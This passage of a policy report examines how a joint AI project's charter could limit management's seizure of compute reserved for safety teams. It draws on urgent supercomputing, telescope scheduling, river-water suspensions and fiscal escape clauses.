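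Slurm can also take more than the urgent job needs. When it fills gaps in the schedule, it reserves whole nodes for the urgent job even if the job needs only part of each. A charter that lets a project take at most 10,000 accelerators should therefore count the accelerators that the safety teams lose rather than the number requested.

### The cost of an interruption

An interruption costs the safety teams the work since their last checkpoint, the time it takes to restart, and the time during which they don't have the accelerators:

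lost accelerator-hours = N × (c/2 + s + D)

Here N is the number of accelerators, c is the time between checkpoints, s is the restart time and D is how long the project keeps the accelerators, with all times in hours. The formula uses c/2 because a job interrupted at a random moment will, on average, be halfway between two checkpoints.

Suppose the hypothetical project takes all 20,000 reserved accelerators, the jobs save their progress every hour, and restarting takes 15 minutes. On average, the interruption loses 10,000 accelerator-hours of work, and restarting uses another 5,000. If the project keeps the accelerators for 72 hours, the safety teams lose a further 1.44 million accelerator-hours. The lost work and the restart together account for only about 1% of the total.

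The loss is much larger if the jobs save no checkpoints. If they had been running for three days on average, killing them would destroy another 1.44 million accelerator-hours of work and double the loss.

But frequent checkpoints take up computing time. If the jobs stopped for one minute every hour to save their progress, the 20,000 accelerators would lose about 2.9 million accelerator-hours a year, twice as much as in the 72-hour seizure. The safety teams would need some checkpoints anyway because hardware fails, but with guaranteed notice of a seizure, they could save less often and still lose almost no work when it came.

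A charter that only refunded lost work would return 10,000 of about 1.46 million accelerator-hours. Many of the protections that supercomputer centres offer work this way. They suit urgent jobs lasting a few hours but would do little for safety teams that lost their accelerators for days.

### SPRUCE and its right-of-way tokens

The most ambitious attempt to organise urgent computing was SPRUCE, the Special PRiority and Urgent Computing Environment. It ran on the TeraGrid, a network of US research supercomputers that belonged to independent centres. In 2007, five of these centres were using it.

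SPRUCE gave scientists 16-character codes called "right-of-way tokens". The designers copied the idea from a US government telephone service that gives hospital managers, fire departments and other officials a card with an authorisation number. In a disaster, the number puts their calls ahead of others when the lines are jammed.

An administrator at one of the centres, or of the TeraGrid as a whole, created each token and specified the machines on which it was valid, its highest permitted urgency, the maximum length of an urgent session, when the token expired and who would be notified of its use. The head of a scientific team then chose senior colleagues, called "first responders", who could activate the token. First responders could give its code to someone else, which was useful if an emergency began while they were away. Whoever submitted jobs still needed an ordinary account on the machine.

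Activating a token started a session, which Beckman and colleagues expected to last 4 to 24 hours. During that time, team members could submit urgent jobs. The system logged every request, including failed ones, and administrators could revoke a token at any time if a team misused it. A scientist given a token for flood forecasts, for example, was not supposed to use it to meet a paper deadline.

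When a session's time limit ran out, the team could submit no more urgent jobs, but those already running could continue. If a joint project's charter had the same rule, a manager could start a month-long training run on the last day of a seven-day seizure. The charter's limit should apply to the use of the accelerators, not only to the start of new jobs.

SPRUCE had three levels of urgency, and each centre decided how to respond to them. Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues, in *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing*, list the responses of a machine run by the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory:

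| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| Yellow (important) | The job moves up the queue |
| Orange (high) | The job runs next, as soon as enough running jobs finish |
| Red (critical) | The job can preempt running jobs |

An earlier version of SPRUCE ran the urgent job next at all three levels of urgency, so a team had no reason to choose yellow over red. Levels of urgency are informative only if users must give something up or provide better evidence to claim the higher ones.

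Beckman and colleagues point out that administrators who issue a token let someone else decide when to interrupt other people's jobs. The administrators still control how many tokens exist and what each one permits. A joint project could divide the power the same way. Its member states could issue a few tokens a year, and management could decide when to use them, provided the charter's trigger had occurred.

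### How a limited stock of tokens rations emergencies

A storm-forecasting project called LEAD used SPRUCE in May and June 2007 and received a limited number of tokens for the tornado season. Its software read the National Weather Service's advisories and activated a token when it found a suitable warning. The trigger therefore came from an agency that gained nothing if LEAD got more computing time. A joint project could use similar triggers, such as an outage report from its electricity supplier.

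With few tokens, LEAD had a reason to use them only for serious storms. A joint project's managers would have the same reason to save theirs. Suppose the member states issue four tokens a year, and each allows management to take 10,000 reserved accelerators for seven days. The most that management can take in a year is

4 × 10,000 × 168 = 6.72 million accelerator-hours

or 3.8% of the reserved total. Even without repayment, the safety teams would receive at least 19.2% of the project's compute instead of the promised 20%. A clause that limits only the length of each seizure gives no such minimum.

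A fixed stock of tokens has two weaknesses. Managers with unused tokens in December may be tempted to use them before they expire, and the tokens may run out before a real emergency. LEAD could in principle have asked an administrator for more. A charter could similarly allow a fifth seizure if two-thirds of the member states agreed, so that decisions beyond the annual limit would pass to them.

Beckman and colleagues also wanted regular drills, like fire drills, to check that urgent programs still worked and that centres would respond as they had promised. The drills use computing time, and it was unclear whose allocation that time should come from. A joint project would need drills too, and they should include handing the accelerators back, which management has the least reason to practise.

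SPRUCE did not last. Leong (2016) explains in *A Robust, Reliable and Energy-aware Urgent Computing Framework for Ensembles of Forecasts* that only one centre ever allowed preemption, because most centres' agreements with their users did not let them pause or delete running jobs. SPRUCE's tokens were well designed, but they could not override these existing agreements. More centres agreed to put urgent jobs next in the queue, but those jobs could still wait a long time. A project that forecast storm surges in North Carolina tried SPRUCE and then moved to its own computer. By the time the TeraGrid was closing, none of its machines supported preemption.

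### What preemption would have cost on SuperMUC

Leong and a colleague tried to persuade such centres to change their policies. In a 2015 study, they calculated the cost of preemption on SuperMUC, a large public supercomputer near Munich. They measured it by the computing time that the killed jobs had already used:

cost of preemption = cost per node-hour × Σ (nodes × hours run so far)

The sum covers every job the centre kills, so it depends on which jobs the centre chooses. The "least cost" model is meant to find the set of jobs that has used the fewest node-hours. It makes one list of the jobs that have used the fewest node-hours and another of those that started most recently, drops any job that doesn't need to be killed, and uses the list with the lower total. The "least disruptive" model kills as few jobs as possible, even if they have used many node-hours.

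The least disruptive and least cost models can lead a centre to kill very different jobs. Suppose an urgent job needs 100 nodes, and the centre can free them by killing either one 100-node job that has run for 20 hours or ten 10-node jobs that have each run for one hour. Under the least disruptive model, the centre would kill the single job and waste 2,000 node-hours, whereas under the least cost model it would kill all ten and waste only 100. Leong expected policymakers to prefer the least cost model and centres to prefer the one that upset fewer users.

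In the dissertation, Leong applied the costs to a flash flood that hit Genoa in October 2014 and caused $303 million of damage. Eight forecasts, each using 640 processor cores for three hours, would have cost €246 on SuperMUC if enough nodes were free. In the worst case, the centre would have had to kill a 512-node job, the largest its queue allowed, in the last of the job's 48 permitted hours. That would have added €6,291.

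The comparison with the total damage is too generous, since no forecast can prevent all of it. Leong's own test is stricter:

computing cost ≤ (1 − α) × damage

where α is the fraction of the damage that would happen even with the forecast. At the exchange rate Leong used, the worst-case total of €6,537 would have been worth paying if the forecast prevented just one 40,000th of the damage. The calculation leaves out the cost to users of having their work delayed, because SuperMUC had no penalty for it. But even a delay that cost a hundred times as much as the lost computing would not have changed the result.

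Preemption for a flood forecast is therefore easy to justify, but the same test is much harder to pass when a joint project wants to catch up with a rival. Under Gan's square-root rule, adding 10,000 of the safety teams' accelerators to 50,000 already on capability research for a week yields only about 16 hours' worth of extra progress, so α could be very close to 1. The project would also lose research that might prevent a disaster, whereas SuperMUC's users mostly lost a few days.

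Leong also put the price of running the Genoa forecasts on machines rented from Amazon at €873. That is more than three times the price on an idle SuperMUC, but less than a seventh of the worst-case price with preemption. Leong still favoured public supercomputers for the largest jobs, because they were more powerful than the machines companies rented out. A joint project might also find it hard to rent 10,000 accelerators overnight. For smaller needs, though, its charter could require management to ask cloud companies for a price before interrupting the safety teams.

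### Whether urgent jobs need to interrupt others

An urgent job may start almost as soon by going to the head of the queue as by preempting running jobs. Maheshwari, Borch and colleagues compared the two approaches at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States in *Evaluating HPC Scheduling Strategies for Urgent Workloads* (2025). They tested the real Slurm software on a new cluster with 20 ordinary processor nodes before it went into service, so the tests disturbed no one.

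A script simulated 20 users submitting jobs at random intervals. The jobs did almost no computing but occupied their nodes as real ones would. The team tried nine combinations of settings and workloads. In the four below, each user submitted 20 jobs with time limits of 3 to 15 minutes, and between 5% and 10% of the jobs were urgent, except in the comparison case.

| Setting | Average wait, urgent jobs | Average wait, ordinary jobs | Work lost |
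|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent jobs | None submitted | 153 minutes | None |
| Urgent jobs run next, without interrupting others | 4.5 minutes | 207 minutes | None |
| Urgent jobs kill others, which do not return to the queue | 1.5 minutes | 198 minutes | 258 node-minutes |
| Urgent jobs kill others, which return to the queue | 5.6 minutes | 221 minutes | At most about 117 node-minutes |

Killing jobs saved urgent users three minutes on average and destroyed work equal to about 13 minutes of the whole cluster's time. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. In the last row, for instance, urgent jobs waited longer than they did without preemption, although being able to interrupt other jobs should not have slowed them down.

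Waiting worked well partly because the jobs were so short that some node was always about to become free. On a machine where jobs run for days, an urgent job at the head of the queue could wait for days too. A joint project's wait would depend on how its safety teams organise their experiments. If their jobs on the 20,000 reserved accelerators each lasted 24 hours and started at evenly spaced times, 10,000 accelerators would become free within 12 hours. Management could take these by delaying new experiments instead of killing running jobs, so the safety teams would lose no unsaved work.

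In another of the tests, urgent jobs filled the cluster for the first 150 minutes. Urgent jobs waited 49 minutes on average because they could not displace one another. Preemption helps only while most jobs lack the right to preempt others, which is another reason to limit the number of tokens.

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend killing other jobs only for urgent work that will take less than about 15 minutes. They say urgent jobs of more than an hour should go to the head of the queue and wait, and centres should protect large, long-running jobs from interruption altogether. By that standard, a joint project would almost never need to kill safety jobs to free accelerators for a week. An exception would be an outage that stopped a system the project could not leave off for even an hour, such as the one that monitors its most capable models.

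### Who bears the lost hours

Supercomputing centres have financial reasons to avoid urgent work. Reuther, Brown and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interactive and Urgent HPC* that centre managers must justify very expensive machines by keeping them busy, often more than 95% of the time. To start urgent jobs immediately, a centre must leave nodes idle or interrupt someone else's job, and both can worsen its utilisation figures.

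If a centre forbids preemption, the person with the urgent job has to wait. If it sets some nodes aside, the centre and all of its users share the loss of capacity. Nickolay, Jung and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Accommodating Real-time Jobs on HPC Platforms* that the US Department of Energy's NERSC centre did this for a real-time queue. Keeping nodes free wastes a lot of compute when emergencies are rare. If the hypothetical project left 1,000 accelerators idle all year, it would lose 8.76 million accelerator-hours, slightly more than it would take from the safety teams in five seven-day seizures of 10,000 accelerators. Those 1,000 accelerators would also be too few to replace even one such seizure.

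When a centre does allow preemption, the owner of the interrupted job usually bears the loss but often gets something in return. Reuther and colleagues mention lower prices and faster scheduling as typical rewards. Examples from individual centres vary a good deal:

| Centre | What users lose | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago and Argonne, 2007 | A red-level job can kill their jobs | A 10% discount on all their computing |
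| University of Pittsburgh | Their jobs stop immediately and start again from the beginning | Free computing, without the usual limits on each group |
| NC State University | Their jobs start again from the beginning | 30 protected minutes for each attempt |

The Chicago discount saves users money only if interruptions waste less than 10% of their computing hours. A user who loses a fraction w of those hours pays 0.9/(1 − w) of the standard price for each useful hour. Users who save their work often will benefit, and Beckman and colleagues wanted the discount to encourage this habit.

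Pittsburgh's users know the terms before they submit a job, because University of Pittsburgh's *Preemptible Partitions* explains that the free jobs borrow nodes from people with a stronger claim to them. The University of Utah CHPC also lends out nodes that belong to research groups, and it publishes how much the owners have used them over the previous two weeks so that guests can estimate how likely they are to be interrupted. Both centers interrupt guests, whereas the management of a joint project would be interrupting the owners of the reserved safety compute.

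At DESY, a German research centre, the scheduler cancels or requeues some jobs to make room for higher-ranking groups, but it never preempts a job that runs in a reservation. That is what "reserved" ordinarily means in computing, and a preemption clause would depart from it. A joint project could instead ask its safety teams to volunteer experiments for interruption. If they volunteered experiments on 5,000 accelerators and the project counted only 90% of the hours against their guarantee, as in Chicago, the same share of the guarantee would cover about 5,560 accelerators. In an emergency, management could interrupt those experiments first, which would make the other 15,000 accelerators less likely to be reclaimed.

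Beckman and colleagues also suggested compensating users after an interruption. A centre could refund the hours that a killed job had used, add some extra time for the inconvenience and move the job up the queue. They were also considering a "resubmit coupon", which would put a similar job from the same user at the head of the queue when the urgent session ended. The user would then lose little more time than the urgent job took.

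A refund and a coupon are enough on a supercomputer because its users usually have a budget of hours. If a scientist has 100,000 hours to spend this year and an urgent job interrupts the work for three days, the scientist still has all 100,000 hours afterwards. The safety teams' share is a continuous supply of 480,000 accelerator-hours a day. If management takes three days of it, returning the accelerators on the fourth day does not restore the lost hours. To make up the loss, the project has to temporarily give the teams more than their usual 20,000 accelerators. How many hours they should receive beyond those they lost depends on how much the delay harmed their work.

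### Interrupting a telescope

Astronomers have the same two kinds of entitlement. Some have a fixed number of hours that the observatory can schedule whenever it likes, and others have particular nights. Those with particular nights lose more from an interruption.

Supernovae, colliding neutron stars and other unpredictable events interrupt telescope schedules. Astronomers who want to study one submit a target-of-opportunity proposal, which describes the kind of event they are waiting for and the observations they would make. A committee compares it with other proposals before the event occurs. If the committee approves it and a suitable event occurs, the team activates its request. The observing time comes out of the team's allocation, so a frivolous activation wastes time the team might need later.

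A joint AI project could treat foreseeable emergencies in this way. Management could submit a plan for a large power failure, and the member states could decide a year ahead how many accelerators it may seize and for how long. During the outage, the member states would only have to check that the event matched the plan. The project could also deduct the accelerator-hours from management's own budget for training models, even though the safety teams supplied the chips.

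Two space telescopes limit the number of interruptions directly. Hubble is a joint project of NASA and the European Space Agency, and the James Webb Space Telescope is a joint project of those two agencies and Canada's. The Space Telescope Science Institute schedules both. It calls a request "disruptive" if astronomers need a response within about three weeks on Hubble or two weeks on Webb, because staff then have to rebuild a schedule that is nearly or completely finished. The institute caps the number of disruptive requests in each yearly cycle. Requests that can wait longer don't count toward the cap.

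This rule limits how much disruption urgent observations cause, rather than how much observing time they use. A joint project could adopt it by limiting seizures of compute at short notice more tightly than those announced three weeks ahead. Managers would then have a reason to plan ahead for a product launch instead of declaring an emergency on the day.

When a disruptive request displaces observations on Hubble or Webb, those observations normally go back into the pool for later scheduling. The astronomers wait longer but keep their telescope time. This form of repayment works because the institute controls the whole schedule and few observations depend on an exact date.

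The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which belongs to a group of mostly European states, makes up missed observations for some users of its Very Large Telescope in Chile but not for others. Astronomers can ask ESO staff to make their observations for them whenever conditions are suitable. If these programmes are unfinished at the end of the six-month observing period, the highest-ranked ones can generally continue into the next period, while lower-ranked ones generally lose their remaining observations. Other astronomers travel to the telescope for nights on fixed dates, and ESO does not replace nights lost to bad weather. Although nobody else has taken their time, the effect on their research is the same as if they had been interrupted and not given the time back.

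A joint project could easily end up with ESO's rule for bad weather. If a power failure stopped a fifth of its chips, management could argue that the safety teams' loss was nobody's fault and that it owed them nothing. That would be reasonable for the chips that failed, but not for any working chips that management then took from the safety teams to keep a training run going.

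## River water reserved for the environment and taken in droughts

Governments in Australia and California have reserved river water for fish, wetlands and forests, and in droughts they have repeatedly let farms and cities take some of it. This resembles reserving compute for safety because the water serves a slow, long-term purpose, and users with urgent needs ask for it whenever there is a severe shortage. The comparison fails in two respects. A joint project can eventually buy more accelerators, which isn't possible with rain, and people need drinking water to survive, which makes running out of it more serious than delaying a training run.

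### Suspended river plans in New South Wales

The Murray–Darling Basin covers parts of four Australian states and the Australian Capital Territory. State water plans protect the basin's rivers by setting aside volumes that nobody may pump and by having dam operators release water to create particular conditions downstream, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Murray–Darling Basin*. In New South Wales, a plan runs for ten years.

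On 7 November 2006, Australia's prime minister and four state leaders met to discuss the drought and heard that it was closer to a one-in-1,000-year event than a one-in-100-year one. Officials would consider draining wetlands and cutting environmental flows to keep towns and farms from running out of water, according to *People first, river second, PM and premiers agree* (Peatling, 2006). Three days later, the New South Wales Minister for Natural Resources, Ian Macdonald, suspended the normal legal rules for distributing water on the Murray, Lower Darling and Murrumbidgee rivers. His orders cite a "severe water shortage" and have no end date (NSW Government Gazette, *Special Supplement*, 2006).

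The orders do not mention suspending the water plans, but the Bureau of Meteorology lists the plans for these rivers among four that stayed suspended until 16 September 2011. If the suspension began with Macdonald's orders, it lasted four years and ten months, nearly half a plan's normal term.

New South Wales suspended parts of its plans again in the next severe drought. In July 2019 the water minister, Melinda Pavey, stopped planned environmental releases on the Macquarie River and lifted a minimum-flow rule on the Belubula. Both orders appear with the NSW Government Gazette's *Water Sharing Plan Part Suspension (Belubula Regulated River) Order 2019* (2019). They are much tighter than the orders of 2006:

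| Part of the clause | November 2006 | July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "severe water shortage" | An "extreme event" |
| Invoker | One minister | The water minister, with the environment minister's agreement |
| Extent | The normal distribution rules for whole rivers | Named clauses of a river's plan |
| Duration | No end date | Until 30 June 2020 at the latest |
| Repayment | None | None |

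The suspension on the Macquarie expired on schedule, and environmental releases could resume. The river's main dam had fallen to 1.5% of capacity in early February 2020 but was above 20% by May, according to NSW DCCEEW's *Macquarie Regulated River Water Source Amendment*, a notice from the state's water department. Rain had made it easy to let the suspension end, so the case doesn't show what the ministers would have done if the dam had still been nearly empty.

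The second minister's signature may have been a weaker protection. The environment minister agreed to both July orders and to another, published in the NSW Government Gazette of 27 August 2019, that let Sydney draw more water from the Shoalhaven River. The shortages were real, so agreement may have been right each time, but both ministers belonged to the same government. If a joint project's charter requires a second person to approve a seizure, that person should not report to the director who wants the accelerators.

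### Water held under a licence

Environmental water can also be held as property. The Australian government has acquired licences to river water by buying them on the market and by paying for water-saving equipment. The Commonwealth Environmental Water Office says these licences carry the same fees, allocation rules and carryover rules as anyone else's. By mid-2012 the government held licences for 1,368 gigalitres (GL, or billion litres) and expected them to yield 984 GL in an average year.

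Licensed water has survived shortages better than water protected only by a plan, although the evidence is limited. On the Macquarie in 2019, the state stopped the planned environmental releases and offered nothing in return for the missed year. It also barred holders of general-security licences, which rank below towns and high-security users, from using the water left in their accounts. But they kept their balances and could use up to 40% of them from July 2020, and the state lifted the restriction in August. During the 2018 drought, the federal government sent 24 GL of its licensed water down the dry northern rivers. Farmonline reported that the state banned irrigators from pumping while the water passed.

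Macdonald's 2006 orders show that the government can restrict the use of water already in a licence holder's account. On the Murray, they limited both high- and general-security holders to 68% of that water. In April 2026, the NSW Government's *Temporary Water Restriction (various water sources in the Northern Murray-Darling Basin) Order* restricted some licence holders' pumping whenever usable water in the upper Menindee Lakes fell below 250 GL. The NSW Irrigators' Council has complained that the state uses temporary restrictions to make permanent cuts without compensation.

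The main advantage of holding environmental water under a licence is that irrigators are subject to the same rules. A minister can suspend an environmental release without taking anything from farmers, but cutting all general-security licences affects thousands of people who will object.

A joint project could create the same alliance by having an independent foundation own the 20,000 reserved accelerators, on the same terms as the project's other users. Suppose management needed 10,000 accelerators in an emergency and could get them only by cutting every user's allocation by 10%. The safety teams would lose 2,000 accelerators instead of 10,000, and the managers of model training would have their own reasons to question the emergency. The project would still have to decide whether the foundation owned a fixed number of accelerators or a share of those still working.

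### Borrowing from the Barmah–Millewa forest

The Barmah–Millewa forest, on the Murray floodplain, depends on periodic flooding. New South Wales and Victoria keep an account of water for it, which irrigators can in effect borrow from. The states' *Operating Rules for the Barmah-Millewa Forest Environmental Water Allocation* (2021) sets out the current terms.

The forest can receive up to 150 GL a year, half from each state. Of this, 100 GL is high-security water, supplied at the same percentage as Victoria's most reliable licences. If those licences receive 60% of their full volume, the forest gets 60 GL. The other 50 GL comes only if enough water has flowed into the main dam over roughly the previous three years. Unused water stays in the account, up to a total of 700 GL.

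Each state may borrow from its half to raise irrigators' allocations to a target. Victoria's target is 100% of its most reliable licences. The New South Wales target is 30% of general-security licences, or 50% in "exceptional circumstances". These exist when the average November allocation over four years, including water carried over, would otherwise be below 50%. New South Wales can't declare them two years in a row. Victoria must also leave up to 10 GL a year for low-level watering if its environmental water holder needs it.

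A state repays the water when it can meet its target without the borrowed water. It returns one litre for each litre borrowed, which favours the account because the account bears a share of the dams' evaporation, but not on borrowed water. After repayment, the rules also protect the forest's water from being lost first when the dam overflows. A spill can normally reduce a state's part of the account to 100 GL, but only to 160 GL if the state borrowed 60 GL the year before.

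Borrowing can still cost the forest a flood. Some releases depend on the account's "usable" volume:

usable volume = total in account − 2 × the larger state's borrowing

Suppose the account contains 480 GL and New South Wales has borrowed 50 GL. The usable volume is then 380 GL, below the 400 GL needed for a release to extend a natural flood in October or November. The forest does not get that release, even though 430 GL of its water is not on loan.

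The rules include a partial safeguard for long droughts. If four years have passed without a release or a four-month flood, they call for a release in October of the fifth year. Either state can still borrow the water that year, but it must first consult the other and document its reasons.

Borrowing appears to be routine. The Ricegrowers' Association of Australia's *Coming Season Murray Allocation Risk Reduced*, written ahead of the 2021 allocation, says that New South Wales has ordinarily borrowed the forest's water to support allocations up to 30% and repaid it once they reached that level. It describes one exception, when the state raised the threshold to 50% after three very dry years. The association, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much its members owe the forest, called the outstanding loan "massive" and welcomed the news that growers would not have to repay it before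 receiving their next allocation.

The states have improved the terms since the interim rules of 2001. A revision approved in 2007 defined exceptional circumstances, added the protection against spills and let the forest use its remaining water while some was on loan. However, no version described in the rules' own history set a date for returning borrowed water. Rain eventually ends a drought, so a state will usually reach its target again, but an AI developer may be short of chips every year. If a joint project had to return the safety teams' hours only when model training no longer needed them, it might never have to return them. Its charter would need a deadline, as some public-finance rules have.

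Water is also easier to lend than computing time. The forest may not need a flood this year, and a dam can hold the water until it does. Taking accelerators from a running experiment is more like borrowing the forest's water in the fifth year of a drought, because the experiment needs the accelerators when they are taken.

### California's temporary urgency changes

The Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet in a delta inland of San Francisco Bay. California's Department of Water Resources runs the State Water Project, and the US Bureau of Reclamation runs the Central Valley Project. Both projects use dams, canals and pumps to supply cities and farms with water from the delta. Their permits require them to let enough fresh water flow through the delta to protect fish and keep out seawater. In a drought, the two agencies can ask the State Water Resources Control Board for a "temporary urgency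 change" to these conditions.

The State Water Board can approve a temporary change only if it finds that the need is urgent, that the change will not injure another lawful water user or unreasonably affect fish and wildlife, and that the change is in the public interest, according to the February 2022 draft of its *Order Denying in Part and Granting in Part Petitions for Reconsideration* (2022). The Board may not find the need urgent if it concludes that the applicant failed to pursue an ordinary change diligently. A temporary change lasts at most 180 days, but the Board can renew it for another 180.

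The Board's executive director can make these findings and approve a change alone, before notifying the public. The State Water Board's *Order Conditionally Approving a Petition for Temporary Urgency Changes* (June 2021) cut the required flow out of the Delta from 4,000 to 3,000 cubic feet per second for two months and relaxed a salinity limit that protected farms there. The Board could do this only because the governor had suspended a law that required it to follow its own water-quality plan.

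The Board relaxed the standards in 2014, 2015, 2021, 2022 and 2023, half of the years in that decade. Its decisions were quick:

| Petition filed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2015 | Granted after 7 days, except for a request for extra pumping |
| 17 May 2021 | Granted after 15 days |
| 1 December 2021 | Withdrawn by the agencies after 48 days |
| 18 March 2022 | Granted after 17 days |
| 13 February 2023 | Granted after 8 days |

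The Board did refuse extra pumping, according to the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance (CSPA, 2015), but objections had little chance to affect its decisions. By the time CSPA objected in 2023, ten days after the agencies' request, the Board had already granted it. The Board ruled on petitions against the June 2021 order on 15 February 2022, six months after the last of the changes had expired (State Water Board, 2022).

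CSPA's *Petition for Reconsideration of 2023 TUCOs* (2023) argues that the two projects have needed operating rules for dry years since at least 2007–2009, and that state and federal agencies have failed to write them. The Board partly shared this concern. In 2021 it ordered the agencies to prepare a strategy for another dry year so that they would need fewer emergency relaxations, and they filed their next petition six months later.

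A joint project could prevent this habit by allowing only one seizure for the same kind of shortage in any two-year period. If management expected the shortage to return, it would have to ask the member states to change the budget or the charter openly.

### What killed the salmon

Winter-run Chinook salmon spawn in the Sacramento River in summer, below Shasta Dam. Their eggs do best in water colder than 53.5°F (12°C), and the river's temperature depends on how much cold water is left in the reservoir. In 2021 only 2.6% of eggs survived to become fry, the lowest rate on record, although almost 10,000 adults had returned, the most since 2006. Survival was nearly as low in the previous drought. CSPA puts it at 4% in 2014 and 3% in 2015, while the Board's figure for 2015 is 4.2%.

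In 2021, the urgency change to Delta flows probably saved some salmon eggs. By sending less water to the sea, the agencies kept an extra 289,000 acre-feet (about 356 GL) in Shasta, which ended September with 1.07 million acre-feet. The Board estimated that without the change, the reservoir could have held less than 800,000, and heat could have killed nearly all of that year's eggs. Even with the extra water, heat killed an estimated 75%. Many spawning fish also lacked thiamine, a vitamin their eggs need to survive.

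The changes were more likely to harm fish in the Delta itself. The threatened Delta smelt live in a brackish zone, which the Board expected lower flows to move up to two kilometres inland, into warmer and clearer water. Nobody could measure the effect, because surveys were catching almost no smelt.

CSPA makes a stronger case, blaming a wider set of decisions that includes large deliveries to farms and a weak plan for controlling river temperatures. The federal project allocated about 1.4 million acre-feet to its Sacramento River settlement contractors in 2021, even after a voluntary reduction. That was nearly five times what the Delta change saved, although the contractors could claim some of it under their own rights. Leaving more water in Shasta would have helped the salmon without reducing flows through the Delta.

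### The water agencies' defence

The agencies faced a real emergency. The two years to September 2021 were the second-driest such period on record in the Sacramento Valley. Between April and May 2021, the cautious forecast of water flowing into the reservoirs fell by 685,000 acre-feet, after farmers had planted crops and the agencies had released much of their stored water. If the reservoirs had run too low to keep seawater out of the Delta, the seawater could have contaminated the drinking water of millions of people. State and federal fisheries agencies did not object to the 2021 change.

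The priority of drinking water, which is hard to dispute, justifies only part of what the agencies did. Farms used 95% of the water that the federal project pumped from the Delta that summer, and towns and industry used 4%. Towns and industry used 68% of the water pumped by the smaller state project. The reported figures imply that they received a little over a fifth of the water pumped by both projects combined. The Board conceded that neither the agencies' request nor its own order had defined "health and safety" needs, and that pumping had exceeded them. Part of the excess occurred because the smallest federal pump runs at a single speed and can't safely be switched on and off often.

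Agri-Pulse's *In round 2 of Delta drought regulations environmentalists seek more cuts* reported that some environmental groups wanted the Board to cut nearly all deliveries except those for human needs and wildlife refuges. That would have overridden some of the oldest water rights in the state and ruined many growers. A less drastic remedy is to decide before a drought which needs come first. *Water entitlements and planning*, from Australia's Productivity Commission, recommends this for both human and environmental needs.

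The equivalent for a joint project would be a list of essential services, with the number of accelerators each needs. If an outage left the systems that monitor deployed models 2,000 accelerators short, management could take only 2,000 from the safety teams. Without the list, management could take 10,000 for "safety and security" and use the other 8,000 to keep a training run on schedule.

### When repayment comes too late

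California's 2021 order required the agencies to consider returning some of the saved water to the rivers the following year, "to the extent feasible". The next year was also dry, and in March the agencies asked for another relaxation. Returning all the water would not have reversed the loss of the eggs that died in 2021. *Thermal bottlenecks constrain early-life survival of native fish in regulated rivers* finds that eggs are most vulnerable to heat early in incubation, so even a short mismatch between spawning and the release of cold water can cause drastic losses.

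Water supplied in later years helps the fish that remain. In 2018 only 2,458 winter-run adults returned to spawn, but the reservoir was fairly full after a very wet 2017. About 26% of their eggs survived to become fry, and nearly 10,000 adults came back three years later. The reservoir's cold water would have produced no fish if no adults had returned in 2018.

The repayment ratio should therefore depend on how much of an hour's value remains when the project returns it:

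repayment ratio = 1 ÷ fraction of value remaining

If a later hour of compute is worth 80% as much to the safety teams as the hour taken, the project must return 1.25 hours for each hour it takes, and if it is worth 10% as much, ten hours. No number of later hours is enough if they are worth nothing to the teams, which happens when the project releases a model before the teams have finished testing it, or when the researchers have left.

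Suppose the project takes 10,000 accelerators for seven days, or 1.68 million accelerator-hours, and a quarter of that time would have gone to testing a model due for release that week. Returning those 420,000 hours a month later would not make the release any safer. The charter should either exempt such tests from seizure or delay the release until the safety teams get their hours back and finish the tests.

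## Emergency exceptions to national debt limits

Governments that limit their own borrowing often set themselves stricter terms than New South Wales and Victoria set for farmers, who can borrow a forest's water with no date for returning it. A fiscal rule is a long-lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper. Governments have suspended and broken these rules often enough for economists to measure how well they work.

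A debt limit protects future taxpayers from a government that wants to spend now, much as a reserved share of compute protects slow safety research from managers with urgent needs. The comparison is weakest on repayment, because money repaid late with interest keeps most of its value, while computing time returned late may not.

### What an exception should cost

Using an escape clause needs to carry a penalty, for reasons explained in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992). This theoretical paper studies a government that wants low inflation but is tempted to let prices rise to boost output. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little when a severe shock hits the economy. Lohmann's solution is for the government to keep the power to dismiss the banker, but to incur a penalty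 for using it. In normal times, dismissal isn't worth the penalty. In an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way to the government to avoid being dismissed.

The threat can therefore work without anyone carrying it out, so the absence of overrides doesn't prove that the banker resisted pressure. For the same reason, a joint project should record accelerators that its safety teams give up "voluntarily". The theory also assumes that the government can choose a banker with exactly the right dislike of inflation, which no real government can do.

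Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, applied similar reasoning to trade agreements. Two governments promise to keep tariffs low, but neither knows how hard its own firms will press for protection in future years. A simplified version of the model needs three quantities. B is what a government would gain this year by raising tariffs anyway, k is the penalty for doing so under the escape clause, and V is what it would lose if it broke the agreement openly and the other side stopped cooperating for good. The government's net gain from each choice is:

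- keep the promise: 0
- use the clause: B − k
- break the agreement: B − V

If k is smaller than V, the government always prefers using the clause to breaking the agreement, and it uses the clause whenever B exceeds k. If k is larger than V, the government never uses the clause, and it keeps its promise unless B exceeds V, in which case it breaks the agreement.

Suppose B is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 each year, and V is 70.

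| Penalty k | Chance of using the clause in a year | Chance of breaking the agreement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 60 | 40% | 0% |
| 90 | 0% | 30% |

With a penalty of 10, the promise has almost no effect. With a penalty of 90, the government never uses the clause, but the agreement lasts only a little over three years on average. The best penalty is just under 70, and even then the government will use the clause in about three years out of ten. A higher penalty would make exceptions rarer but put the whole agreement at risk. To avoid that risk, the parties would have to make the agreement more valuable, which raises V. In the full model, V also depends on k, because an agreement is worth little if all the parties constantly escape it.

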